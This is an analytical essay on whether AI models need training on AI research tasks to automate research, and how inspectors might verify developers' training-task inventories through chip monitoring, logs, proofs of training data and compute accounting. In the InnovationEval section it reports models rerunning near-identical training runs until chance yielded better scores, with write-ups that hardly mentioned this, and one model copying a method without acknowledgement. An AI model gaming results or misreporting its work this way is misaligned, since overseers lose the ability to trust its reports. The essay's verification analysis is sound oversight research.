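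The study provides much less evidence about AI research itself. None of the six benchmarks is dedicated to AI research. SWE-Marathon includes some machine learning engineering, and Terminal-Bench 3 has some machine learning tasks, but the researchers don't report separate scores for that work. Such scores would mean little anyway, since the trained model solved only eight Terminal-Bench 3 tasks across all fields. The researchers also don't break down the 1,700 training tasks by subject, so some may have involved machine learning code. Each result comes from a single run, and the researchers didn't train a second copy of the model on other tasks for comparison. Surge AI also benefits commercially if customers believe that its tasks improve models broadly.

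An earlier experiment by the same group suggests that training in one field can improve a model's performance in another. It trained a model on long office tasks that included no software engineering, and the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. If practising office work makes a model better at repairing software, an inspector can't assume that each of a model's abilities comes from training on that kind of task. But repairing software is quite different from discovering a better way to train AI.

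Transfer also depends heavily on what is being tested. *GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) used the same method to train three copies of a four-billion-parameter model, one on 100 games, one on 100 maths problems and one on 100 coding problems. Each copy then made three attempts at each of 3,100 reasoning puzzles. The original model's accuracy was 56.0%. Training on coding raised it to 59.0%, on maths to 62.3% and on games to 63.5%.

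Training on coding therefore helped less than half as much as training on games or maths. Changes on separate tests of competition maths and software repair were inconclusive. Puzzles are a poor stand-in for AI research, and a model this small may learn differently from a large one, so the figures don't predict how much coding practice would help a leading model do AI research. But Creus Castanyer and colleagues varied the subject while keeping the training method fixed, which is the kind of comparison needed to support the fourth premise.

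### Skill at designing experiments

A model seems most likely to need training on research tasks to learn which experiments are worth running. Field and colleagues' interviewees often expected this skill to come later. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured a large part of it in *TasteVal*.

In their test, the model never writes code for the experiments. It reads a research problem, such as choosing pretraining data, and describes an experiment in words. A separate coding agent carries out the experiment on one H100 GPU and reports the results, and the model then designs the next experiment. It can use up to 40 hours of GPU time. The researchers also hired 24 human experts, who worked under the same limits and with the same coding agent, and kept the best expert attempt at each of the eight tasks as the baseline. For any given score,

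compute multiplier = GPU-hours the expert needed / GPU-hours the model needed

A multiplier of 2 means the model reached the expert's result in half the time. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37, while GPT-4, from 2023, had 0.03. Every run used the same coding agent, so better programming by the tested models doesn't explain the rise.

Whether this counts against the fourth premise depends on how the models acquired the skill. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that developers may not yet be training models for this skill directly, and that it may be improving as a by-product of general progress. If so, models have already overtaken experts at an important part of research without the training on research tasks that they would need if the premise were true.

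Their own data give some reason to doubt this. Before GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, the multiplier doubled with every 15.7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability. Since then, it has doubled with every 4.6 points. If experimental skill were purely a by-product of other training, the multiplier might have kept a steadier relationship with general ability, so the change could be a sign that developers began training on something closer to research. It could also mean that experimental skill improves quickly once a model can reliably follow a long series of results. Outsiders would need the developers' lists of training tasks to distinguish the two explanations.

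The multiplier also covers only part of research, because the researchers chose the problems and the model could check its progress against a clear score. When the researchers withheld the scoring method on four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop's size. They also examined 540 of the models' final submissions and found no truly new components. Most submissions either tuned a known method or combined several. The human experts' submissions contained none either, so this doesn't distinguish the models from people on these tasks.

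### Where good engineering isn't enough

The gap between engineering and research is easier to see in tests of more open-ended work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, a team that includes Sayash Kapoor of Princeton gave an AI agent the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked each paper's own authors to grade the result. One question was how to control a chatbot's personality precisely, and the other was how to detect faults in a certain kind of neural network. The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and $3,000 of computing credit for each question.

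The agent handled the engineering well. It ran hundreds of experiments without getting stuck on errors, and it noticed when it had made something up. But *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), Huxiu's republication of an account by *Nature*'s publisher, reports that the authors gave it only two points out of six for one project and one out of six for the other. The agent settled on a hypothesis too early, did not go back when its method failed, and reviewed its own work too leniently. It also left much of its time and computing power unused. Some experts blamed the surrounding software, which the team is still improving, for not constraining the model enough. Two projects with one model, since overtaken by stronger ones, can't settle how well AI does research, but they show that an agent can be good at engineering and still do poor research.

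*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test that is closer to the work a developer would want from an automated researcher. In this test, InnovationEval, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each and told them to invent a better post-training method. Epoch AI judged their methods against Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human-invented method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. It chose SDPO because neither model had seen the SDPO paper, and it cut off their internet access.

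Neither model found anything comparable. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement once the researchers accounted for how much its method slowed training, or 35% on a generous assessment. It seems to have copied older methods. Fable 5's method gave no improvement. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, and their write-ups made little or no mention of this. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, but add that recent models do far better than those of a year earlier.

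GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which came out later and had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, also failed to match its results. Astra did best, with a partial copy of SDPO that it didn't acknowledge. Fable 5.1 began to implement the method but gave up after several bad results. A model with strong programming skills can therefore fail to make a new training method work even if it already knows the method.

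Models in both *TasteVal* and InnovationEval handled random variation between runs poorly, which suggests that research tasks might teach a skill that ordinary coding tasks don't. In *TasteVal*, the best human experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely did so. In InnovationEval, the models exploited this variation to make useless methods look good. A software test usually gives the same result every time, so a model trained mostly on software has had little reason to learn to account for chance. Research tasks could teach this, but only if the grader reruns the final method under fresh conditions. A grader that accepted the best score from many runs would reward models for exploiting the variation.

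None of this establishes that training on research tasks is necessary, because outsiders don't know what these models trained on. If the models had trained only on ordinary coding, their failures would suggest that coding isn't enough, but if they had already trained on many research tasks, the failures would suggest that those aren't enough either.

### AI assistance at Anthropic

A model can speed up research without doing research on its own. For *Automation of AI R&D* (2024), Owen interviewed AI researchers who thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. Most of them also predicted that an AI able to solve the engineering tests of the time would significantly accelerate AI research, even though those tests didn't require coming up with ideas.

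METR has since looked for such an acceleration inside Anthropic. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its staff spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees, and studied internal data on test results, computing, staffing and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025, the models' scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4.

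METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the extra speed, which would mean that AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Applying the same share to the lower estimate of 1.4 gives about 1.3. Lorica (2026) explains in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, where progress may be faster than in messier work.

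Help with programming could explain a large part of this. Thomas Kwa, of METR, estimated how much Anthropic's researchers would gain if they produced eight times as much code as before. If coding had taken up half their time, and extra code could partly make up for a shortage of other work, a standard economic formula gives

8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

so each researcher would achieve almost three times as much. If extra code can't make up for other work at all, each project still needs the same hours of thinking and discussion, and the gain is only

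1 / (0.5 + 0.5/8) ≈ 1.8

Under that assumption, it could never exceed 2, even if coding took no time. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions, and a researcher's output isn't the same as a company's rate of progress. But under either formula, a model that only writes code could speed up research considerably.

Anthropic sells Claude to programmers, and its own staff use Claude along with models it hasn't released. Training Claude for ordinary customers would therefore speed up Anthropic's research even if the company had never used a research task. A model can contribute to faster AI progress without any sign of that purpose in the inventory of its training environments. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for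 automated research, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

METR's estimates don't show how much of the help came from coding practice and how much from research tasks. If coding practice was enough, a similar company's models could accelerate research even if an inspector found no research tasks there. If research tasks mattered, Anthropic's customers may be using models trained partly for AI research, and a ban on such training would affect commercial products.

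### Necessary, efficient or sufficient

A model probably doesn't need training on research tasks to assist human researchers. Training on ordinary coding tasks can make a model a better programmer, as Surge AI's experiment shows, and better programming speeds up research. An agreement meant to stop AI from accelerating research at all could not rely on finding research tasks in a developer's training environments.

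It is unknown whether a model needs training on research tasks to do research without people. The poor results on open-ended projects show that a model can have engineering skill without research skill, but they don't show that a developer needs research tasks to teach the latter. A model might learn to revise a failed hypothesis by debugging difficult software, or to deal with random variation by testing advertisements. It could also learn a lot about research from papers and discussions in pretraining. Mehta and colleagues cite an argument by Yang Yue and others that much of what RL adds is reliability at producing solutions the original model could already sometimes find. If that applies to research, general RL might bring out research ability that the model already had from pretraining.

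The case that research tasks are an efficient way to train research ability is stronger, but it rests more on reasoning than on measurement. Practice usually helps most with the thing practised. Models did better on machine learning tests after RL on SandMLE's small artificial tasks, and after training to imitate attempts at ML-AutoResearch's generated tasks. But both comparisons are between a model before and after training, so they don't show how much it would have improved if the developer had spent the same money on training it on ordinary coding.

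The cost of experiments also matters. Suppose a coding attempt and a research attempt each cost $7.50 in text, and the research attempt also uses one GPU for 24 hours at $2 an hour. The research attempt then costs $55.50, or 7.4 times as much, so it is the better purchase only if it adds more than 7.4 times as much research ability. That may be possible for skills that coding tasks barely train, but it's unlikely for general carefulness. Predicting the results of past experiments avoids the GPU cost, so it could be cost-effective even if each attempt taught the model only a little more than a coding attempt would.

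There is little reason to think that training on research tasks is sufficient to produce research ability, at least with the kinds of tasks that researchers have described publicly. Si and colleagues' model, for example, learned only to make safe, minor changes to pretraining code. Leading developers have more money and better models, but if they have trained heavily on research tasks, the failures in InnovationEval suggest that this training had not been enough by mid-2026. A developer with research tasks in its inventory may therefore be trying to automate AI research without being close to succeeding.

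### An experiment to compare the two kinds of training

A direct test would start with identical copies of a strong model. One group would train on ordinary coding tasks, another on AI research tasks, and a third on an equal mixture, with an untrained copy as the baseline. The researchers would have to remove machine learning repositories from the coding tasks, because fixing thousands of bugs in PyTorch might teach a model a good deal about training AI. They would also have to make the comparison twice, once with the same number of attempts in each group to find out which tasks teach more, and once with the same total cost to find out which tasks a developer should buy.

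The tests should measure research separately from programming. *TasteVal*'s setup would work well for testing experiment design, since every model uses the same coding agent. The researchers would need to add tasks without a clear score, and some that call for a new method, as InnovationEval does. They should keep all the test tasks away from anyone who builds the training tasks. An ordinary coding benchmark would show whether the coding group had learned anything.

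A single comparison at one budget could show which kind of training was more efficient, but not whether research tasks were necessary. To test that, the researchers would have to increase the training in steps and plot each group's research ability against cost. If the coding group kept improving and eventually reached the research group's level, training on research tasks would be a cheaper way to reach that level, but not a necessary one. If the coding group levelled off well below the research group while the research group kept improving, the fourth premise would look much stronger. If both groups levelled off below human researchers, neither kind of training would be enough to match them at that scale.

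Small differences would be hard to detect. Most of the uncertainty in *TasteVal*'s results comes from having only eight tasks, on which models' relative performance varies greatly. Halving the width of its intervals (on a logarithmic scale) would take about 32 tasks. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, so testing one model with six runs per task would cost about $54,000. Testing 10 models (three separately trained copies in each of the three groups, plus the baseline) would cost about $540,000. The training would cost extra, and each step up in the amount of training would require another round of tests. A leading developer could easily afford this and would be well placed to supply realistic research tasks, but a rival government might not trust a result that the developer produced alone.

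The answer might also depend on how capable the model is. A weak model may need training on research tasks to learn what a stronger one can work out from general training, so an inspector couldn't safely assume that a result for one generation of models holds for the next.

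## What an inspector could see, and what would stay uncertain

An inspector who can open a task and its grader can usually tell whether the task is AI research, but only for the tasks they get to see. The argument's fifth premise is that an inspector can see the whole task inventory. How much anyone can learn about the inventory depends on their access. An outsider has public records and leaks, a monitor in the data centre has measurements of the chips, and an inspector inside the company can read the tasks themselves.

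Seeing only part of a developer's inventory weakens the evidence from finding nothing more than the evidence from finding something. In the earlier example, 60% of developers targeting automated research had tasks on their own pretraining code, compared with 10% of other developers. Suppose an outsider has a one in ten chance of noticing such tasks where they exist. The outsider will notice them at 6% of the developers targeting automated research and 1% of the others. The ratio is still 6, so noticing them raises the probability that a developer has this aim from 20% to 60%, as before. But noticing nothing lowers it only to 19%, whereas an inspector who searched the whole inventory and found none could lower it to 10%. This assumes that developers with this aim guard their tasks no more carefully than others do. If they are more careful, both results are weaker evidence.

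### Orders, leaks and prompts

Developers buy many of their tasks from a few suppliers, so one supplier's files can show what several rivals want. Mercor is a start-up that hires professionals to write training tasks and mark models' answers. Weinberg and Hornstein report in *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* that Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from makers of foundation models. Mercor has told potential investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

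*Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that hackers broke into Mercor in March 2026 through a tampered version of LiteLLM, a widely used open-source library. A group called Lapsus$ claimed to have taken four terabytes of data, including source code and video interviews with experts. The asking price was allegedly $1 million for a non-exclusive copy. Kannegieter notes in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* that Mercor pays its contractors more than $1.5 million a day to produce such data.

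Meta paused its work with Mercor within days. Two sources told WIRED that the pause was indefinite and that other leading developers were reconsidering their own contracts, according to a repost of its article, *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach* (2026). A Meta spokesman confirmed the pause, according to a news report reposted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors data handling*. Meta had not resumed the work by July, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. That month Mercor announced that it was buying Deeptune, the start-up that simulates office and DevOps work, so Mercor's files will probably hold more RL environments.

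Kannegieter writes that Meta reportedly feared the hack had exposed how developers build their models. Developers had earlier stopped buying from Scale AI once Meta had absorbed much of it. Both episodes suggest that developers think their orders reveal their plans. But Meta's pause is weak evidence of what the files contained. Kannegieter says it is unclear how much of the stolen material was training data or trade secrets and how much was information about the experts. Meta also had other reasons to pause, since the breach led to a class action affecting more than 40,000 people.

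Suppliers also know what foreign developers want. Roko's Basilisk, a newsletter, reports that the Chinese company Tencent asked American suppliers for training data on finance, cybersecurity and "self-improving AI systems". If the report is right, the request is close to the kind of evidence a rival government would want. But one data supplier used the phrase "recursive self-improvement" to sell a task about reordering warehouse stock, so an analyst would need to see the tasks Tencent received before concluding much from the wording of its request.

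The trade is large enough to be worth watching. Two data-labelling entrepreneurs told Forbes that China's six largest AI developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies, according to Roko's Basilisk. The entrepreneurs based the figure on market-size estimates from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026), the figure covers more than RL environments, and the reports give no separate estimate for them. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia, partly to win more Chinese customers.

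Scale AI refuses to sell to Chinese developers. Fenkell (2026) defends the policy on the company's behalf in *Training Data Is a National Security Asset*, arguing that training data carries "the priorities of the labs that commissioned it" and shows where American AI is heading. Scale competes with Mercor and benefits if customers worry about where their data goes, although a supplier is also well placed to know what orders reveal. In November 2026, two US House committees recommended that Congress examine sales to China. A ban would deny Chinese developers the data, but American officials would lose a possible source of information about what those developers want.

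A developer's prompts to someone else's model can also give outsiders evidence of what it is targeting. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill Claude, and infers from their prompts what they were targeting.

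| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | What the prompts sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, marking answers against a rubric, and answers to political questions that would pass censorship |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, and vision |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding by agents, and the use and coordination of tools |

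DeepSeek used rubric prompts to make Claude act as a grader, supplying rewards for training another model with RL. Anthropic also says that some distillers use Claude to generate the tens of thousands of tasks that an RL run needs.

Anthropic's inference depended on volume. Thousands of customers might innocently ask Claude to act as an expert data analyst, but tens of thousands of variations on that prompt from hundreds of coordinated accounts show what the accounts are targeting. Similarly, a single task about tuning a language model would mean little in an inventory of environments, but 10,000 of them would be hard to explain by chance.

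The prompts give little reason to suspect these developers of automating AI research, since a company would want coding, tool use and data analysis for ordinary products. But the prompts don't rule this out, because they show only what each company sought from Claude. Outsiders also can't check Anthropic's reading of the prompts, and Anthropic competes with all three companies and uses the case to argue for controls on chip exports.

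Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that version within 24 hours. A rival government with a similar view of a developer's traffic could track shifts in the developer's priorities almost as they happened.

Orders, leaks and prompts can't show the tasks a developer builds for itself, and these are likely to include many of its research tasks.

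### What the chips would show

A monitor who can measure a data centre's chips but not read what runs on them would find RL harder to recognise than pretraining. In pretraining, thousands of chips repeat the same calculation for weeks and constantly exchange information about how to change the weights. In RL, the model has to generate attempts before it can learn from them, and this requires much the same work from the chips as answering customers. In both cases, the chips load the weights, process a prompt and produce one token after another.

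Writing the attempts usually takes most of the chips' time, though this isn't obvious from the arithmetic. As a rule of thumb, a model that uses N weights per token needs about 2N operations to write a token and 6N to learn from it. But tokens have to come one at a time, and the chips spend much of that time waiting for data from memory. If they reach 5% of their top speed while writing and 40% while learning, which are illustrative figures, the times per token are in the ratio

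2/0.05 : 6/0.40 = 40 : 15

so writing takes 73% of the time. If the developer also discards half of the attempts because their groups gave no signal, the share rises to 84%.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought inspectors would find it difficult to tell what chips are doing from measurements such as power consumption if a government was trying to deceive them. They thought it might become feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code, because they could then record the measurements that each kind of work produces on those machines. They were more hopeful about limiting how fast data can flow between groups of chips, so that a group could send out text but could not efficiently share a large training run with other groups. This limit would work better against pretraining than RL, because most of an RL run is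 spent generating attempts, which are text that the groups could still exchange. Scher and Thiergart focused on pretraining and wrote that agreements might later have to cover post-training too.

A monitor would be able to see accelerators inside the environments but might not be able to tell what they were being used for. Si and colleagues' pretraining task, for example, used 1,024 GPUs for many short training runs at once. A team of human researchers comparing settings could produce the same pattern. To tell the two apart, a monitor would have to know whether a person or a model had proposed the experiments, and whether anyone used the results as rewards.

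Scher includes automated classification of chip activity among the 28 mechanisms and compares it to the tools cloud companies use to catch customers secretly mining cryptocurrency. Covering all the relevant chips would be difficult. Scher cites an estimate by Peter Barnett that researchers developed about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips, and knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Even a perfect monitor of accelerators would miss research tasks that don't use them, such as predicting the results of past experiments.

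### Reading the tasks on site

An inspector would learn the most from seeing the tasks and the training logs. For each task, a useful log would contain the instruction, the files, the grader, and the model's attempts and their rewards. The attempts matter because a task can train something other than what its builder intended. For example, Yang and colleagues' model solved a machine learning competition without using any machine learning.

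At Mechanize's figure of 64 attempts per task and 500,000 tokens per attempt, the log for 100,000 demanding tasks would contain 3.2 trillion tokens. At four bytes per token, that is about 13 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives. No team of people could read it all, so software would have to do most of the reading.

Scher describes two mechanisms that would apply. In a review of training data, the developer logs its data and inspectors check that it complies with the agreement's restrictions. These might concern the subjects the data covers, the amount that is AI-generated, or the models that produced it. Scher warns that improvements to data are hard to define and classify. In AI-assisted code review, an AI system screens all of a developer's production and research code, and possibly its experiment logs and documents, and reports only what is relevant to compliance. In one of Scher's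 examples, it reports that some code implements a new training algorithm. For RL, it might report that a task's grader trains a language model and rewards a lower loss.

Even an accurate AI reviewer would raise many false alarms. Suppose an inventory is as large as *Avalon-M1*'s, with 2.2 million tasks, and 1,000 of them are AI research. If the reviewer recognises 90% of the research tasks and wrongly flags 1% of the others, it will report about 900 real cases and 22,000 mistakes, so only about 4% of its reports will be right. It would do better to review the 147 environments first and then read individual tasks in the suspicious ones. Human inspectors could check a list of 147 environments themselves.

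Scher raises two further problems. Outside inspectors have to know that the review happens every time it should, and they have to trust the AI reviewer to be competent, resistant to manipulation and not itself working against the inspection. That trust is harder to justify if the best available reviewer is a model made by the company under inspection or by its rival.

Another of Scher's mechanisms is meant to catch models doing forbidden research, but it would also cover RL. Inspectors could apply classifiers to everything that models read and write on monitored chips, including prompts, tool use and outputs. During RL, that would include each task's instructions and everything the model did in response, so inspectors would not need to know in advance whether the chips were serving customers or training a model. Many companies already screen their models' work for other forbidden uses. Scher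 thinks it would be fairly easy to add AI research to the list, but very hard to prove to outsiders that the screening covers everything.

### Proving which data trained a model

A log is useful only if it describes the training that produced the model. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way to check this, called a proof of training data. The developer gives a verifier the training data in order, the training code, and copies of the weights saved during training. The verifier can repeat part of the training from one saved copy and see whether it leads to the next. The developer must also commit in advance to the random seed, the number that determines the software's random choices, so that it can't pick a convenient one afterwards.

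Repeating the training takes a lot of compute, so Choi and colleagues added a test that takes less. A model is temporarily better at predicting text it has just trained on. If a saved copy of the model shows no such improvement on the data that supposedly came just before it, the training record is probably false.

A chain of this kind would also help to show that the declared data are complete. If those data account for every step from the starting weights, through each saved copy, to the finished model, then little undeclared training could have taken place. Scher cites the work but says it needs further research before inspectors could use it.

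RL makes each part of this harder. The verifier can't receive the data before training begins, because the model generates its attempts during training. Repeating an attempt from the same starting point may not reproduce it, since a tiny rounding difference can change one token and everything after it. The environment can also behave differently the second time, for example if a program takes longer to run.

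A developer could save the attempts instead, and a verifier could then run three checks on a sample of them. First, the saved copy of the model should assign the recorded tokens roughly the probabilities in the log. This takes little compute, because a model can evaluate all the tokens of a finished text at once instead of generating them one by one. Second, the grader should return roughly the recorded reward. Third, training on the attempts and rewards should produce the recorded change in the weights.

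The second check can take a lot of compute for AI research tasks, where grading means training a model again. Si and colleagues ran up to 8,704 experiments on their pretraining task. Rerunning 1% of them would take about 290 GPU-hours, which a large developer could easily spare. The new losses wouldn't exactly match the originals, so the two sides would have to agree on how large a difference to accept.

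A model can also learn from other models, which is harder to inspect. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, was trained partly on the outputs of specialist models. Even a perfect record of the final model's own training would include those outputs but not the tasks the specialists were trained on. The verifier would need a similar record for every model that supplied training data, and couldn't get one if the data was taken from another company's model without permission, as Anthropic says happened with Claude.

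### Traces in the finished model

If the records are incomplete, an inspector might look for evidence in the model itself. Researchers have long tested whether a model was trained on a particular text by checking whether it predicts the text unusually well. This test should be less sensitive for RL, which usually trains the model only on tokens it generates, so the model may not get better at predicting the task's instruction and files.

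In *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025), Tao and colleagues found that existing methods for detecting whether a model had trained on a problem did little better than guessing when the model had met the problem only in RL. Their own method relies on the fact that a model tends to settle on one narrow way of solving a problem it has practised. They ask the model to solve a problem, then to try a different approach, and compare how uncertain it was about its words each time. If the two patterns of uncertainty are very similar, the model has probably practised the problem. This worked noticeably better than the older methods on maths and logic problems.

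An inspector would need a copy of the suspected task to use such a test. The test might confirm that a developer had trained on a task that leaked from a supplier, but it can't identify tasks that nobody outside the company has seen. Long research tasks would also be harder to test than maths problems, because an agent can reach the same result in many ways and each attempt costs far more.

A model's abilities are less precise evidence. Scher suggests that outside evaluators look for improvements that a developer's declared computing and methods can't explain. They might find something like the sudden improvement in experimental skill that Jaffe and Sherburn observed. Scher notes that nobody can yet predict well how a change in training will affect a model's abilities, and that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. An unexplained gain would therefore justify a closer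 look at the developer, but it wouldn't prove a violation.

### Showing that nothing is missing

It is much easier to show that a list is true than to show that it is complete. An inspector can check the truth of an inventory by sampling it. If 1% of the entries misdescribe their tasks, a random sample of 300 will include at least one of them with probability

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

But a sample of any size drawn from the list can't reveal a task that isn't on it.

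To test whether the list is complete, the inspector has to sample something other than the list. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of everything its chips do, verifiers check the register, and the data centre then shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. An inspector could adapt this to RL by picking random moments on random chips and asking for the attempt or weight update that was under way. If undeclared training took up 1% of the chips' time, an inspector who checked 300 such moments would have a 95% chance of catching some of it.

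How much this can rule out depends on the size of the hidden training. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators provides 216 million accelerator-hours in 90 days. At Mechanize's figure of $480 per task and an assumed $2 per hour, one run over 100,000 demanding research tasks would use 24 million hours, or 11% of the total. If Greenblatt is right that the true computing cost may be a third of the price, the run would still use nearly 4%, and either amount would be hard for someone accounting for the cluster's hours to miss.

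A smaller run would be much harder to catch. Si and colleagues' whole pretraining experiment took about 29,000 GPU-hours, or 0.013% of the cluster's time, and an inspector would need about 22,000 random checks for a 95% chance of catching it. That experiment taught its model little, but the training run that improved Kimi K2.7 Code on long command-line tasks would have needed only about 52,000 accelerator-hours at its estimated cost of $104,000, or 0.024% of the total. Compute accounting could therefore give strong evidence against a large hidden programme of research training, but very little against a modest one.

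All of this applies only to chips the inspectors know about. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem for any restriction on AI research. Once AI systems are good at research, a covert project would need only computing power, not the rare human experts whom an intelligence service might otherwise watch.

Employees may be the best source of evidence about what a developer's inventory leaves out, because someone who built a set of tasks will know that it is missing. Scher ranks whistleblowers among the most useful mechanisms and suggests copying a US Securities and Exchange Commission programme that gives informants 10–30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Inspectors could also interview researchers, as the Chemical Weapons Convention already allows at chemical plants. A weaker option is to have at least five employees from different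 divisions regularly sign statements of compliance, which Scher thinks would be cheap but would not work against a highly competent adversary. These methods may become less useful as AI agents take over building tasks, because fewer people will know what is in the inventory.

### Keeping the tasks secret

A complete inventory would be among the most valuable documents a developer owns, because it would show a competitor which products were coming, which abilities the developer was struggling to train, and how to build the tasks. An inspectorate that collected inventories from every leading developer would be an even more attractive target for hackers than Mercor, so it makes more sense for inspectors to examine the tasks on the developer's premises.

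An AI reviewer that releases only a verdict would help. Scher and Thiergart discuss trusted execution environments, a type of hardware that could support this. The hardware runs only code that both sides have approved, and neither side can see the other's sensitive data. The developer could load its tasks, the inspector could load its classifier, and only the result would leave the machine. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing AI chips were secure enough to withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

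The developer could also record a digital fingerprint of each task file at the time of training. This is a short code calculated from the file, and it changes if even one character of the file does. The code reveals almost nothing about the file's contents, but it would prevent the developer from secretly rewriting a grader before an inspection. Scher suggests a similar measure for software, a signed record that auditors can examine later. Fingerprinting wouldn't reveal a file that the developer had never recorded.

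Secrecy is harder to preserve when the inspector and the developer disagree. Suppose an inspection concludes that an inventory contains forbidden research tasks, and the developer replies that the tasks involve GPU kernels for its chatbot. Someone then has to look at the tasks, and the developer can defend itself only by revealing some of what the arrangement was meant to protect. Publishing how much computing went to each broad kind of task would settle many suspicions without exposing individual tasks, but it would still show competitors much about the developer's plans.

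### Evaluators already inside

Some outsiders already work inside leading developers. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that the company had given six METR employees access similar to its own staff's, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators place in banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

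Scher offers the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent. It has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and a plant's owner can't refuse them. This is stricter than the arrangement at Anthropic and OpenAI, where evaluators are present by agreement with the companies.

These arrangements show that a developer can let outsiders see sensitive work without publishing it. Evaluators with this access are far better placed than other outsiders to ask which tasks a model trained on and to notice when an answer doesn't fit what they have seen. But their job is to assess risks, not to certify to a foreign government that a task inventory is complete. China would have little reason to accept the word of an American non-profit, particularly when the developer can remove passages from the non-profit's reports, as Anthropic did with METR's earlier assessment.

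### What the law requires

The main laws on AI transparency fall far short of requiring a task inventory. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template from the European Commission. The template covers both pretraining and post-training, but its headings are broad sources, such as public datasets, licensed data, web pages, users' data and AI-generated data. A developer could mention its RL data under one of these headings without listing the tasks, describing the graders or saying how much it trained on each task. The summary helps copyright holders and others find out whether a developer used their material, and they don't need that detail to do so.

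California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Neither law requires developers to disclose their RL tasks. A framework may describe how the company tests for dangerous abilities, including the ability to automate AI research, but those tests concern the finished model more than its training.

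SB 53 also protects employees who report catastrophic dangers or violations of the law. An employee who thought a secret research programme was dangerous enough could report it under this protection. The law would be less help to an inspector checking whether a list of tasks was complete, because no American law yet requires developers to submit such a list, so leaving out a task breaks no law.
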